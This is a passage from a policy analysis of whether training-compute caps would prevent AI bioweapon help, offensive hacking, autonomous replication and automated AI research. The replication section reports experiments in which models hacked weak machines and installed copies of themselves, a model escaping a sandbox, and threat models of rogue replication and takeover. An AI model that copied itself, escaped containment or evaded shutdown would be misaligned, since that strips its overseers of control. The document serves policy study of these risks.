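OpenAI filtered hazardous biology from the pretraining data for gpt-oss-120b too. That filter may partly explain why the retrained model still fell short of the threshold. If so, an unfiltered model might reach it with less compute than the earlier estimate suggests. Inspectors can count chips from outside but can't see which documents a developer removed, so they would need access to the data to enforce a cap that allowed larger runs for developers who filter.

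### Where the cap would have to sit

On the most cautious reading of OpenAI's tests, models first gave novices useful help in August 2025, at about 5 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute. Sixteen months later, the same ability would take about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the requirement falls 1.8-fold a year (the slow end of the historical range), about 1.2 × 10^24 if it falls threefold, and about 2.3 × 10^23 if it falls tenfold. A cap has to be below the requirement to exclude the ability, so MIRI's limit of 10^24 would be low enough at the two slower rates but not at the tenfold rate.

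All three figures are below the training compute of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, whose weights are free to download. Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights Meta released in 2024, was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, although with older methods. A cap can't recall these copies. If these models already give useful help, the cap could only prevent better versions. If they don't, as the laboratory trial of models from a similar period suggests, nobody knows how much more training compute a model would need to do so, and the case for a cap this low is weaker.

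Help with new weapons is a better target because Anthropic judged that no model had fully crossed that threshold by November 2026. The cap could also be higher. Nesov guesses that training a model as good as Fable 5 would now take about 10^26 FLOP. A cap slightly below that would hold general models near the level that already worries Anthropic, though it would have to fall as methods improved. It would do little to limit small design models, and would have prevented the crop-protection work that supplied the best evidence of the danger.

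### Cheaper measures

Most of the alternatives act on the materials, the users or the finished model, so they leave training alone.

DNA synthesis screening applies whether people use downloaded or commercial models. Companies that make DNA to order can check customers and compare orders with known dangerous sequences. In 2025, however, many suppliers were outside the industry's voluntary screening group and had no strong legal duty to check. Models may also help people evade checks. Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5.1 could produce working designs for ten pathogens that could pass screening, and the model met all the criteria for only one pathogen. Anthropic doubts that such scores predict real success and plans to drop the test. Screening does not address chemical weapons or pathogens obtained in other ways.

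In a 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, biology experts put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. They raised this to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio's tests suggested o3 had already done. With mandatory DNA screening and strong safeguards on models, their estimate fell to 0.4%. These are opinions about an event with few precedents, but they come from the people best placed to judge, and they suggest that most of the added risk could be removed without limiting training.

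Unlike a cap on training compute, access controls can distinguish a cancer researcher from an anonymous user. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), biomedical organisations apply for the less restricted version. Such controls are imperfect. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from 2025 models despite their safeguards, although companies have since strengthened those safeguards.

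Access controls work only while the developer alone has the weights. Anthropic thinks a determined, well-resourced state could have a "significant chance" of reaching Mythos 5's unrestricted biological abilities, for instance by stealing the weights. For models past the threshold for new weapons, it recommends industry-wide security roughly at RAND's SL4, a level meant to withstand most operations by leading state hackers. The best reason to prefer a cap is that nobody can steal or publish the weights of a model that was never trained.

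The biological case for a cap applies mainly to state programmes and well-funded teams seeking new weapons. A rule against publishing the weights of models that fail a biological test would keep novices from misusing future models at much lower cost than a cap, and DNA screening would also cover models already released. If states want a cap for biological reasons, they should aim it at new weapons, set it near the present frontier, and have the other controls in place whatever limit they choose.

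## Offensive cyber capability

A compute cap aimed at hacking would weaken defenders along with attackers, because a company securing its software has to find the same flaws that attackers look for. This makes it harder to justify than a cap aimed at new pathogens, since a vaccine maker can do useful work without knowing how to build a biological weapon.

### What attackers and defenders could gain

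Every large program contains mistakes, and some of them let an outsider read private data or run commands. Attackers most value zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that the software's makers don't know about and so haven't fixed. They also need an exploit, code that uses the flaw, and few people can write one for well-protected software. An AI model that finds flaws and writes exploits supplies that skill. A model could also run a whole intrusion, from a first look at a company's network to control of it, which can take human experts days or weeks. Because an operator can run thousands of copies of a model, attacks that once needed a skilled team for each victim could hit many victims at once. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026), in a one-page summary of a June executive order on AI, describes nearly the same concern about models that find unknown flaws, generate working exploits and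 run complex operations with little human input.

Models don't gain all hacking abilities at once. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by British and American government institutes, examined a Chinese model whose weights anyone can now download. The institutes used ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in exploiting each of 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. Kimi K3 scored 32%, while the leading US models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, the ability to run any command on the target, whereas the strongest models in the comparison did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. Yet Kimi K3 did complete a simulated attack on a network. A model can evidently take over a weak network before it can break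 a well-protected browser, so the level of a compute cap against hacking would depend on which of the two it was meant to prevent.

Defenders have some advantages. A software maker can search its own code before release, and one fix protects every customer who installs it. But attackers need only one flaw that the maker missed, and many hospitals, factories and small firms install fixes late or run equipment that nobody updates. Better AI might eventually favour defenders by leaving few flaws in new software, but it might still favour attackers for as long as the old software stays in use.

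In August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than a hundred other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks on hospitals, water treatment plants and other infrastructure (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). Some of them sell both AI models and protection against such attacks. The companies also wrote that AI is already giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Intelligence agencies had given the same timescale in June, in a statement quoted by NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*.

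Cyberattacks have killed very few people so far, and victims can usually restore their systems. Attacks would have to become far more harmful to match the pandemic risk that motivates a compute limit based on biological capability, perhaps causing long failures of power, water or hospital services across whole countries.

### How fast the ability has grown

The UK's AI Security Institute has tested models' hacking skills since 2023, and has had to keep building harder tests. Its simplest are capture-the-flag challenges like those OpenAI used to test gpt-oss-120b, graded from non-expert to expert level. No model could complete an expert-level challenge before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed them 73% of the time, according to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Each success rate is an average over five runs, with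 up to 50 million tokens per run.

Such challenges test one skill at a time. To test a whole intrusion, the institute built The Last Ones, a simulated company network that an attacker takes over in 32 steps. It estimates that a human would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in three of ten attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview could not complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which represents the kind of equipment that runs industrial plants. It got stuck in the ordinary office systems that came first, so its failure is weak evidence of how well it can attack industrial equipment.

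A month later, a newer version of the same model finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

Neither simulation has staff watching the network or security software that reacts to attacks, and the model isn't penalised for setting off alarms. If attempts are independent and each has a 30% chance of success, an attacker who can make five has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once, but on a network with alert staff the first failure may end the attack. The institute concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company systems once it has access to the network, but the institute can't say whether the model could defeat good defences. It is now planning simulations with active monitoring.

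The institute also tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete, measured by the time a person would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months (about 2.8-fold a year). By February 2026 it had revised its estimate to 4.7 months (almost sixfold a year). Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then "substantially exceeded" the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, though it is not yet clear whether that was a single jump.

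Developers' own results changed just as quickly. On 1 September 2026, about six months after releasing GPT-5.4 with safeguards for High cyber capability, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached "critical", the next level up. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that the company planned to release Astra widely but limit its strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers at first. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, reports that every publicly evaluated model scored zero on CyScenarioBench, another hacking test, at the end of 2025. Irregular found that Kimi K3 could keep a long attack going and recover from failed approaches much more consistently than earlier downloadable models, though the model's searches for new flaws still stopped short of a proven break-in.

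### Whether a training cap would hold it back

Moonshot, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models, has provided the most useful evidence on where an AI model's hacking skill comes from. In October 2026 it released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it built by training Kimi K3 much further. It removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data so that the model would not extend what freely available models can do. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores on Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws.

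| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the data cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival downloadable model | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but removed only about a sixth of its gain over Kimi K3. The rest most likely comes from general programming skill, since the released model came within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a test of coding agents. Someone who can understand a large program, run tools and correct their own errors has most of the skills that hacking requires. Moonshot may also have missed some of the relevant data, but a filter strict enough to remove the hacking skill entirely would probably have to remove much ordinary programming and security work too. Data filtering looks more promising for biology, where dangerous knowledge is easier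 to separate from the rest.

The same scores are evidence against capping only pretraining. The two Kimi models share a base model, but three months of further training raised the score from a third to more than four-fifths. The newer version of Mythos Preview doubled the earlier version's success rate on The Last Ones within about a month, probably with little additional compute. Because success is easy to check automatically, developers can improve hacking skill by reinforcement learning without enlarging the base model. A treaty would need to count post-training compute, as California's law does, or limit it separately, as MIRI proposes.

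Even a full count of training compute would exclude the compute attackers use to run the model. The AI Security Institute gave models up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at its simulations, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that limit. For a large model that uses 5 × 10^11 parameters for each token, the invented figure used earlier for a teacher, an attempt of that length would need about 10^20 FLOP at two operations per parameter. That is roughly 28 hours of an H100's full output, or $50 of rented time. Ten thousand such attempts would use as much compute as a training run at MIRI's limit.

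It is also hard to know where to set a cap. OpenAI's retrained gpt-oss-120b, trained with about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, completed none of the simulated network attacks in August 2025. Anthropic has not published a figure for Mythos Preview, and Nesov guesses that the Mythos and Fable models used more than 10^26. The compute needed for a whole intrusion on a weak network might therefore have been anywhere in a range at least twentyfold wide. Training methods also improved between the two tests.

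The range matters less now that the weights of Kimi K3 and DeepSeek's model are free to download. The UK institute puts such models four to seven months behind the best closed ones, according to The Decoder. At the institute's February estimate of the doubling time, this lag means closed models can handle tasks roughly 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. A cap could at most preserve this difference and prevent whatever larger models would add to it.

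### The June order and the pause on cryptography

No government has yet limited AI training because of cyber risk. The White House's 2 June executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs federal agencies to develop cybersecurity standards for advanced models, according to Reuters' *Trump signed order to promote advanced AI innovation and security* (2026). The order also asks leading companies to share their strongest models with the government for a cybersecurity review, but does not require them to.

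Ten days later the Commerce Department took a much blunter measure, ordering Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person, anywhere, access to its Mythos and Fable models, including its own foreign staff. The company could not separate foreign from American users at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. Lawfare describes this as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

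Officials gave general legal grounds for the order. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, lists them as a statute on emerging technologies and the risk that military intelligence services, including those of China and Russia, would obtain the models. According to public reports that Mayer Brown cites, the capability behind the order was hacking. A US company had told senior officials that researchers could get past the safeguards and use the models' unrestricted ability to find zero-day flaws and write working exploits. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* identifies the company as Amazon, an investor in Anthropic.

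Anthropic replied that the demonstration had revealed only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. In its account, reported by The Decoder, the supposed bypass consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix the bugs in it. Thousands of programmers make the same request every day, and a safeguard that refused it would make the model useless to defenders. Nearly 80 security executives and experts argued in an open letter that the order had taken the best models away from defenders while Chinese downloadable models were only months behind. Bracy quotes a former UK armed forces minister as saying that British hospitals lost access as well.

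On 26 June the Commerce Department exempted selected organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure, but only for Mythos 5. The same day, at the government's request, OpenAI limited its newest models to a small group of partners. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the department withdrew the order on 30 June, after 18 days. The order shows that a government can act against a single model very quickly, but it took effect only after Anthropic had trained and released both models.

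Later in the year concern moved to cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages, payments and passwords private. In July Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two results researchers had obtained with Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other was a new attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither affected any system in use.

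Unreleased models went further. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly stated that their researchers had separately used such models to find weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies see no immediate threat to the public, and newer standards designed to resist quantum computers are unaffected. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough compute.

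The National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-breaking agency, asked the companies to pause this research. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026), which carries a Reuters report based on two unnamed sources, says that Anthropic paused in October and Google in November, and that OpenAI has paused too. VandeHei is less sure that every company complied. In their joint statement, the companies don't mention a pause and argue that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. The NSA is also considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work, give the agency a first look at significant findings, and limit what customers can do with commercial models.

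The main objection to a pause is that rivals will make the same discoveries. Christopher Soghoian, a security expert, told Reuters that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". One of Reuters' sources said the pause has already set Anthropic back nearly two months, when some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind. But a pause also reduces the danger of theft. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China could steal the American work and use it to make progress on encryption.

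If the companies are right about what they could already achieve, a limit on training would do little to prevent offensive cyber capability, because they would probably use the extra compute to run existing models for longer. Aguirre's speed limit for running AI, 10^20 FLOP per second, would still allow nearly 10^25 FLOP a day.

### A cap against staged release, access controls and patching

Anthropic and OpenAI already practise staged release, in which the people who maintain important software get a strong model first so that they can find and fix flaws before attackers have a similar one. If downloadable models trail the strongest models by four to seven months, defenders can count on about that much time, provided nobody steals the weights sooner. A large software company can fix many flaws in that time, but a rural hospital with old equipment may not. Faster patching, including using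 AI to write and test fixes, would help such places more than another month's lead over attackers.

Access controls work less well for hacking than for biology. A request for help with a dangerous virus stands out, but a request to find the bugs in a program looks the same whether or not the person owns the program. Companies can check who their customers are and watch for attacks on outside systems, but they can do neither for a downloaded model. The British and American institutes found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits.

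Changing the internet's cryptography takes much longer than repairing a program. Anthropic and OpenAI have moved their own switch to the newer standards forward from several years out to the first half of 2027, but few organisations have their resources. Attackers can also record encrypted messages now and read them once a method exists, so later repairs would not protect those messages. If any cyber danger justified a cap, it would be this one, but a narrow restriction on cryptographic research addresses it more directly and does not limit other training.

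A cap has one advantage over these measures. A model of fixed skill can find only some of the flaws in a given program, so if models stopped improving, defenders could in time fix most of the flaws that attackers with the same models could find. Without a cap, each new generation of models finds flaws that the last one missed, and defenders have to search again.

That advantage depends on attackers obeying the cap. In biology, a state that secretly trained a forbidden model would still face the same vaccines and disease surveillance. In cyber conflict, it would have a better tool for finding flaws than any defender who obeyed the cap. Governments that want to keep their own cyber weapons also have a lasting reason to cheat, and better training methods make cheating easier every year.

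None of the treaty proposals compared earlier sets its compute limit mainly on cyber grounds. Al Ramiah and colleagues include cyberattacks among the harms they want to prevent, and California's law counts certain cyberattacks as catastrophic, but neither derives a compute threshold from them. A cap adopted for another reason might somewhat slow the growth of models' hacking skill, and its drafters would have to decide whether defenders could keep post-training existing models to find software flaws. Software security would need an exception like those MIRI's draft allows for, but inspectors would struggle to tell a model trained for defence from one trained for attack.

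## Autonomous replication

A model that can take over a weakly defended network could also install a copy of itself there. If the copy could do the same elsewhere, switching off the original machine would no longer stop the model. Scientists' statements on AI "red lines" often include this ability, and some researchers say models crossed that line in 2024. Researchers generally agree that models can copy themselves onto a machine that a tester provides, but no published test shows a copy surviving while people try to remove it.

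### What the ability includes

METR's *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) gave the original account of autonomous replication and adaptation, the combined ability of an AI agent to acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to new challenges "in the wild". A system can have this ability even if it can't break out of its developer's computers, because people may publish or steal its weights. The agents METR tested completed only the easiest of 12 relevant tasks.

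To replicate autonomously, an AI system needs a copy of its weights. Users of a downloadable model already have the weights, but a closed model would have to take them from its developer. The system also needs computing power, which requires either money to rent machines or a way to take them over. It must install itself so that the copy responds and can use tools. It must also keep running after owners, cloud companies or police notice it, and adapt when one of its methods stops working.

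Adapting here means changing plans, which a model can do without changing its weights. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) points out that copying a weights file produces a perfect copy, so models copied this way can't evolve. Its experiments use tiny models (10,000 to 1.2 million parameters) that write the design, training code and training data for their own offspring.

A model that copies itself because a person told it to can still have the capability for autonomous replication, since a capability is what a system can do, not what it tends to do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts both instructed and unprompted replication. The more the tester supplies beyond the instruction, the less of this capability the test measures. If the tester provides the machine and the login, the test covers little more than installation.

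A system that copies itself in a sandbox, a closed-off test environment, also shows only part of the ability, because nobody there checks its identity, bills it or tries to delete it. Escaping from a sandbox is not replication either. In one incident, Claude Mythos Preview escaped one without copying its weights anywhere.

Whether a system replicates autonomously is harder to decide when people rent its machines and pay its bills. One test is whether it would keep running if those people stopped helping. If it depends on one sponsor, police can end it by arresting the sponsor. If it earns money and could easily replace the people it hires, it depends on humans only as a business does, and it should count as autonomous.

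### What the tests found

In 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, which has 20 groups of tasks that simplify steps such as passing a financial company's identity checks or buying computing power from a cloud provider. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 groups. An agent that succeeds in 7% of single attempts would have a better than even chance of this.

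The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) tracks 11 of the 20 over time. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models exceeded 60%. They did best at obtaining money and computing power, and worst at installing copies and keeping access to machines. The institute thinks they would probably fail in real conditions, where a system must complete every stage in sequence without being noticed. A system with a 60% chance at each of four stages would complete all four only 13% of the time.

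In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024), researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai gave two downloadable models a single task: to replicate themselves as a running instance on the local device. Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with 72 billion parameters, produced a separate working copy in nine of ten trials, and Meta's Llama 3.1, with 70 billion, did so in five. Neither model refused. In some of its failures, Llama started a dummy program instead of the model. Another attempt failed when the system shut down its own model while trying to clear a fault.

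The same group extended the test to 32 models in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025). Each model had ten trials to log in to a separate container, a kind of virtual machine, and start a copy there. The instructions included the login details, but the models had to find and install missing software within 40 minutes or two hours, depending on their size. Eleven models succeeded at least once. The two best, with 123 billion and 32 billion parameters, each succeeded in seven of ten trials. The smallest model to succeed had about 14 billion parameters, and the paper gives success rates of both 10% and 30% at that size. Only models that scored above 39 on LiveBench, a test of general ability, succeeded.

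*SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter standard that also requires copies to persist and work in different computing environments. It grades copying and persistence separately and reports significant obstacles to persistence in both downloadable and closed models. The models lost track of earlier information and made poor decisions when several agents had to work together.

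The 2026 study by Air and colleagues at the American group Palisade Research was the first to combine hacking with copying. An agent received a single instruction to break into a deliberately vulnerable machine and set up a working model there. The results below exclude runs in which the model refused, which made up more than half of GPT-5.4's runs.

| Model | Model it had to copy | Runs that produced a working copy |
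|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 47 |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 85 |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 16 of 48 (33%) |

Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (2026) describes chatbots copying themselves and lists the Claude and GPT models among those tested. But those models installed Alibaba's model instead of copying themselves, because their own weights were on their developers' servers. Their scores show skill at installing a model on new machines, but to copy itself, a closed model would also have to obtain its own weights.

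The Qwen models copied themselves. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from one rented machine to three more in 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the four machines were on three continents. It broke into each new machine through a different weakness, and the researchers stopped the chain after the third copy.

All these targets had one planted flaw and no security software, and the researchers told the agent which machine to attack. Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, expects the results to look much less alarming in a company with even moderate monitoring, according to Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*. Experts who spoke to Live Science for *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worried more about criminals using agents to automate known attacks than about AI getting out of control.

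### Why experts disagree about the line

The Fudan group defines self-replication as making a separate, running copy with the same functions on a device the system can access. By that definition, models achieved self-replication in 2024. METR now describes the danger as "rogue replication", in which a system operates independently of humans, acquires and keeps the resources it needs, and evades shutdown. None of the experiments tested all of these abilities together.

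| Part of the ability | RepliBench, 2025 | Pan and colleagues, 2024 and 2025 | Air and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Simplified tasks | Already on the machine | Already on the machine |
| Computing power and money | Simplified tasks | Supplied | Break-in to a weak machine chosen by the testers |
| Installing a working copy | Simplified tasks | Full task | Full task |
| Persisting | Simplified tasks | Nobody trying to remove the copy | Three copies in a row, with no defenders |
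| Adapting | Not tested separately | Finding missing software | Different weaknesses on different machines |

METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in late 2025 and examined whether rogue replication was close. The model had an even chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours and 42 minutes. In a deliberately aggressive forecast, METR projected that OpenAI's models would reach 13 hours and 25 minutes by April 2026. It judged that agents below 20 hours would be very unlikely to manage rogue replication, because evading police and fraud investigators requires far more reliability than passing a test. Earlier agents had solved hour-long programming problems but still made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine.

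That argument is no longer very reassuring. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 extended well beyond 20 hours in early 2026, and developers have released stronger models since. *Algorithmic perfection*, a forum post, attributes a higher mark of 40 hours to METR. A model that passes either mark may still be unable to replicate in the wild, but testers can no longer rule out replication from task length alone.

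*Smokey, This is not 'Nam*, a 2026 forum post, argues that models are already far past the line. Its evidence is Anthropic's statement that Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the company's automated autonomy tests. Those tests mainly assessed whether the model could do AI research, so they are weak evidence about replication. The post is more convincing when it complains that each new capability leads to an argument about definitions after companies have released the model.

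### The case for preventing it before training

A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, as Anthropic did in June, but a self-replicating system has to be stopped on every machine it has reached. METR also wrote in 2023 that the risk from such a system is hard to bound. Safety assessments usually assume that a model has certain tools, funds and supervisors, and a system that can acquire resources can change all of these. Supporters of a cap can therefore argue that the only safe time to act is before the weights exist. That argument applies whether a criminal releases the system or it spreads on its own initiative.

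The argument depends on copies multiplying faster than people can remove them. A population of copies grows only if each one produces, on average, more than one successor before somebody shuts it down. In the last stage of Palisade's laboratory chain, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 6% of the runs it didn't refuse. At that rate, a copy would need about 17 suitable targets to produce one successor. Defenders can shrink the population without finding every copy, just as health officials can end an epidemic without vaccinating everyone.

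AI systems are also harder to hide than ordinary computer worms. Qwen3.5-122B takes up about 119 gigabytes and needs two H100s. Air and colleagues note that few servers open to the internet have suitable chips, and think finding vulnerable ones is probably the main obstacle to replication in the wild. More capable models usually need even more hardware. But the 27-billion-parameter Qwen runs on a single chip that rents for one or two dollars an hour, and a system with money could rent machines instead of breaking into them. If its copies split into many groups with separate accounts and methods, they might be as hard to eliminate as some criminal networks.

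### Harm depends on what else the system can do

A system that copies itself but can do little else might be no worse than existing malicious software. Replication mainly multiplies other abilities, so a thousand copies of a model that can attack hospitals are far more dangerous than a thousand that can only send spam. METR treats both rogue replication and AI that speeds up AI research more than tenfold as precursors to AI takeover. It also notes that AI agents might sabotage their developer from within, which requires no replication.

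OpenAI reduced the category's importance in April 2025. Its framework gives full safeguards to "tracked" dangers that meet five criteria:

- there is a plausible route to severe harm, which means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage;
- testers can measure the ability;
- the harm would be severe;
- it could not happen with tools available without frontier AI;
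- it would be immediate or impossible to remedy.

OpenAI moved autonomous replication to a list of research topics because it considered the threat model too immature. It also narrowed the definition to systems that cause severe harm without using any ability it tracks elsewhere. Under that definition, a system that spreads by hacking, as in the Palisade test, is a cybersecurity problem, which leaves few cases where replication would be the main danger. Anthropic made a similar change. Air and colleagues report that the company once required stronger safeguards for models with this ability, downgraded the ability to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and dropped it from that set of thresholds in 2026.

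Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that defending only against dangers someone can describe in detail is bound to fail, especially with autonomous replication. This is a good reason to keep testing for autonomous replication, which is a small burden on developers, but a weaker reason for a measure as burdensome as a cap on training compute, because nobody has yet spelled out the harm.

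### The compute level that would have blocked it

The Fudan results allow a rough estimate of how much training compute was enough for plain copying. Meta trained Llama 3.1 70B on more than 15 trillion tokens, and Alibaba trained Qwen2.5-72B on 18 trillion. At six operations per parameter per token, that comes to about 6 × 10^24 and 8 × 10^24 FLOP. If Alibaba used the same amount of text for its smaller models, the 32-billion-parameter version took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP and the 14-billion-parameter version about 1.6 × 10^24. To prevent even occasional successes, a cap would therefore have had to be below 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP in September 2024, when Alibaba released those models.

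After 27 months of better training methods, reaching the same level would take about 4 × 10^23 FLOP if the compute required falls 1.8-fold a year, 1.4 × 10^23 if it falls threefold a year and 9 × 10^21 if it falls tenfold a year. All three are below MIRI's limit. The 16 H100s that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored could perform 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP in about 14 weeks.

A model may not need much more training compute to break into a weak machine and copy itself there. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which uses about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters for each token, did this in 4 of 31 runs. Its pretraining would have reached 10^24 FLOP only if Alibaba had used about 55 trillion tokens, three times as many as for Qwen2.5. This calculation leaves out post-training. Its predecessor, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, has the same number of parameters and failed in all 25 runs. These small samples suggest that changes in training,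 rather than model size, made the difference.

No model has yet demonstrated the whole of autonomous replication, including surviving efforts to stop it, so nobody can estimate how much training compute it requires. *Algorithmic perfection* raises the possibility that a model with 7 to 70 billion parameters, fine-tuned for the purpose, could spread across the internet. A compute cap low enough to prevent that would be almost impossible to enforce. If surviving requires a model to be as reliable on long tasks as the best current ones, a cap slightly below the present frontier might delay autonomous replication, but states would have to agree on that cap without knowing which case applies.

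Autonomous replication works better as a warning threshold than as the capability a compute limit is set to prevent. Evaluators can test its parts separately, and if a model passed, governments would know that a stolen or published model might soon be impossible to withdraw. They could then require stronger protection of weights, forbid developers to publish models that pass, and make cloud companies check who rents large groups of chips.

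The Fudan dispute shows why states would need to agree in advance on what counts as autonomous replication. A demanding standard might require a system's copies to keep running for a month in a closed test network, using resources the system obtained itself, while a security team tried to remove the copies. A system copying itself on request would be an earlier signal, and 2024 models already did this.

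## Automated AI research

In 2025, OpenAI removed autonomous replication from its list of tracked dangers but kept AI self-improvement. An AI system that could do the work of AI researchers would help its developer build a stronger system, which would then do the same work faster. Each better training method found along the way would also lower the compute needed to train systems capable of hacking, weapons advice or autonomous replication, so a cap meant to prevent any of those would stop working sooner.

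### From assistant to researcher

AI first speeds up researchers, who choose what to investigate while the AI writes code, starts runs and summarises results. It then replaces people on tasks with a clear goal and a score that someone can check, such as making a training program run faster. Under full automation, it also does the harder work of choosing the questions, deciding which results to believe and training the next model. Recursive self-improvement can begin well before then, since researchers who work faster with today's model finish its successor sooner.

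The leading companies are well into automating AI research. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Anthropic published research in June 2026 arguing that Claude was writing the large majority of the code merged into the company's codebase. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), models from early 2025 slowed software developers down, while newer ones speed them up.

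Faster coding does not speed up research by the same amount. Kwa, a researcher at METR, considers the case where the rest of the work can't be sped up. If that work took half of a researcher's time before, even instant coding could at most double their output. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions.

### Where companies draw the line

Anthropic's threshold has two tests, and a company reaches it by meeting either one. OpenAI has two levels. Their wording dates from April 2025, and OpenAI began rewriting its framework in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

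| Company and test | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, replacement test | Models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers", at a cost within a factor of five |
| Anthropic, doubling test | "Dramatic acceleration": AI progress runs at twice its earlier pace, and automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling |
| OpenAI, High | The model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 |
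| OpenAI, Critical | A research agent better than human scientists, or a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |

The doubling test is stricter than it sounds because progress must reach double the fastest pace that Anthropic sustained over at least three model generations without much help from AI. The trend must also look likely to bring further acceleration. An earlier version described the test as compressing two years of progress into one. Anthropic clarified the wording in April because readers could take it to mean doubling researchers' productivity, a much smaller change.

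Anthropic gives the example of a year in which training compute and efficiency each grow threefold, for a combined 9-fold gain. Doubling that pace would mean a combined gain of about 81-fold in a year. If compute still grew only threefold, efficiency would have to improve 27-fold.

Development does not end when a model meets a threshold. OpenAI requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model as well as before its release, and Nolan describes this as a pledge to pause until better controls exist. Anthropic plans ambitious security projects, public risk reports, and logs of all critical development work, which AI systems would search for threats. It also recommends much stronger measures for the whole industry but writes that it can't commit to following them alone.

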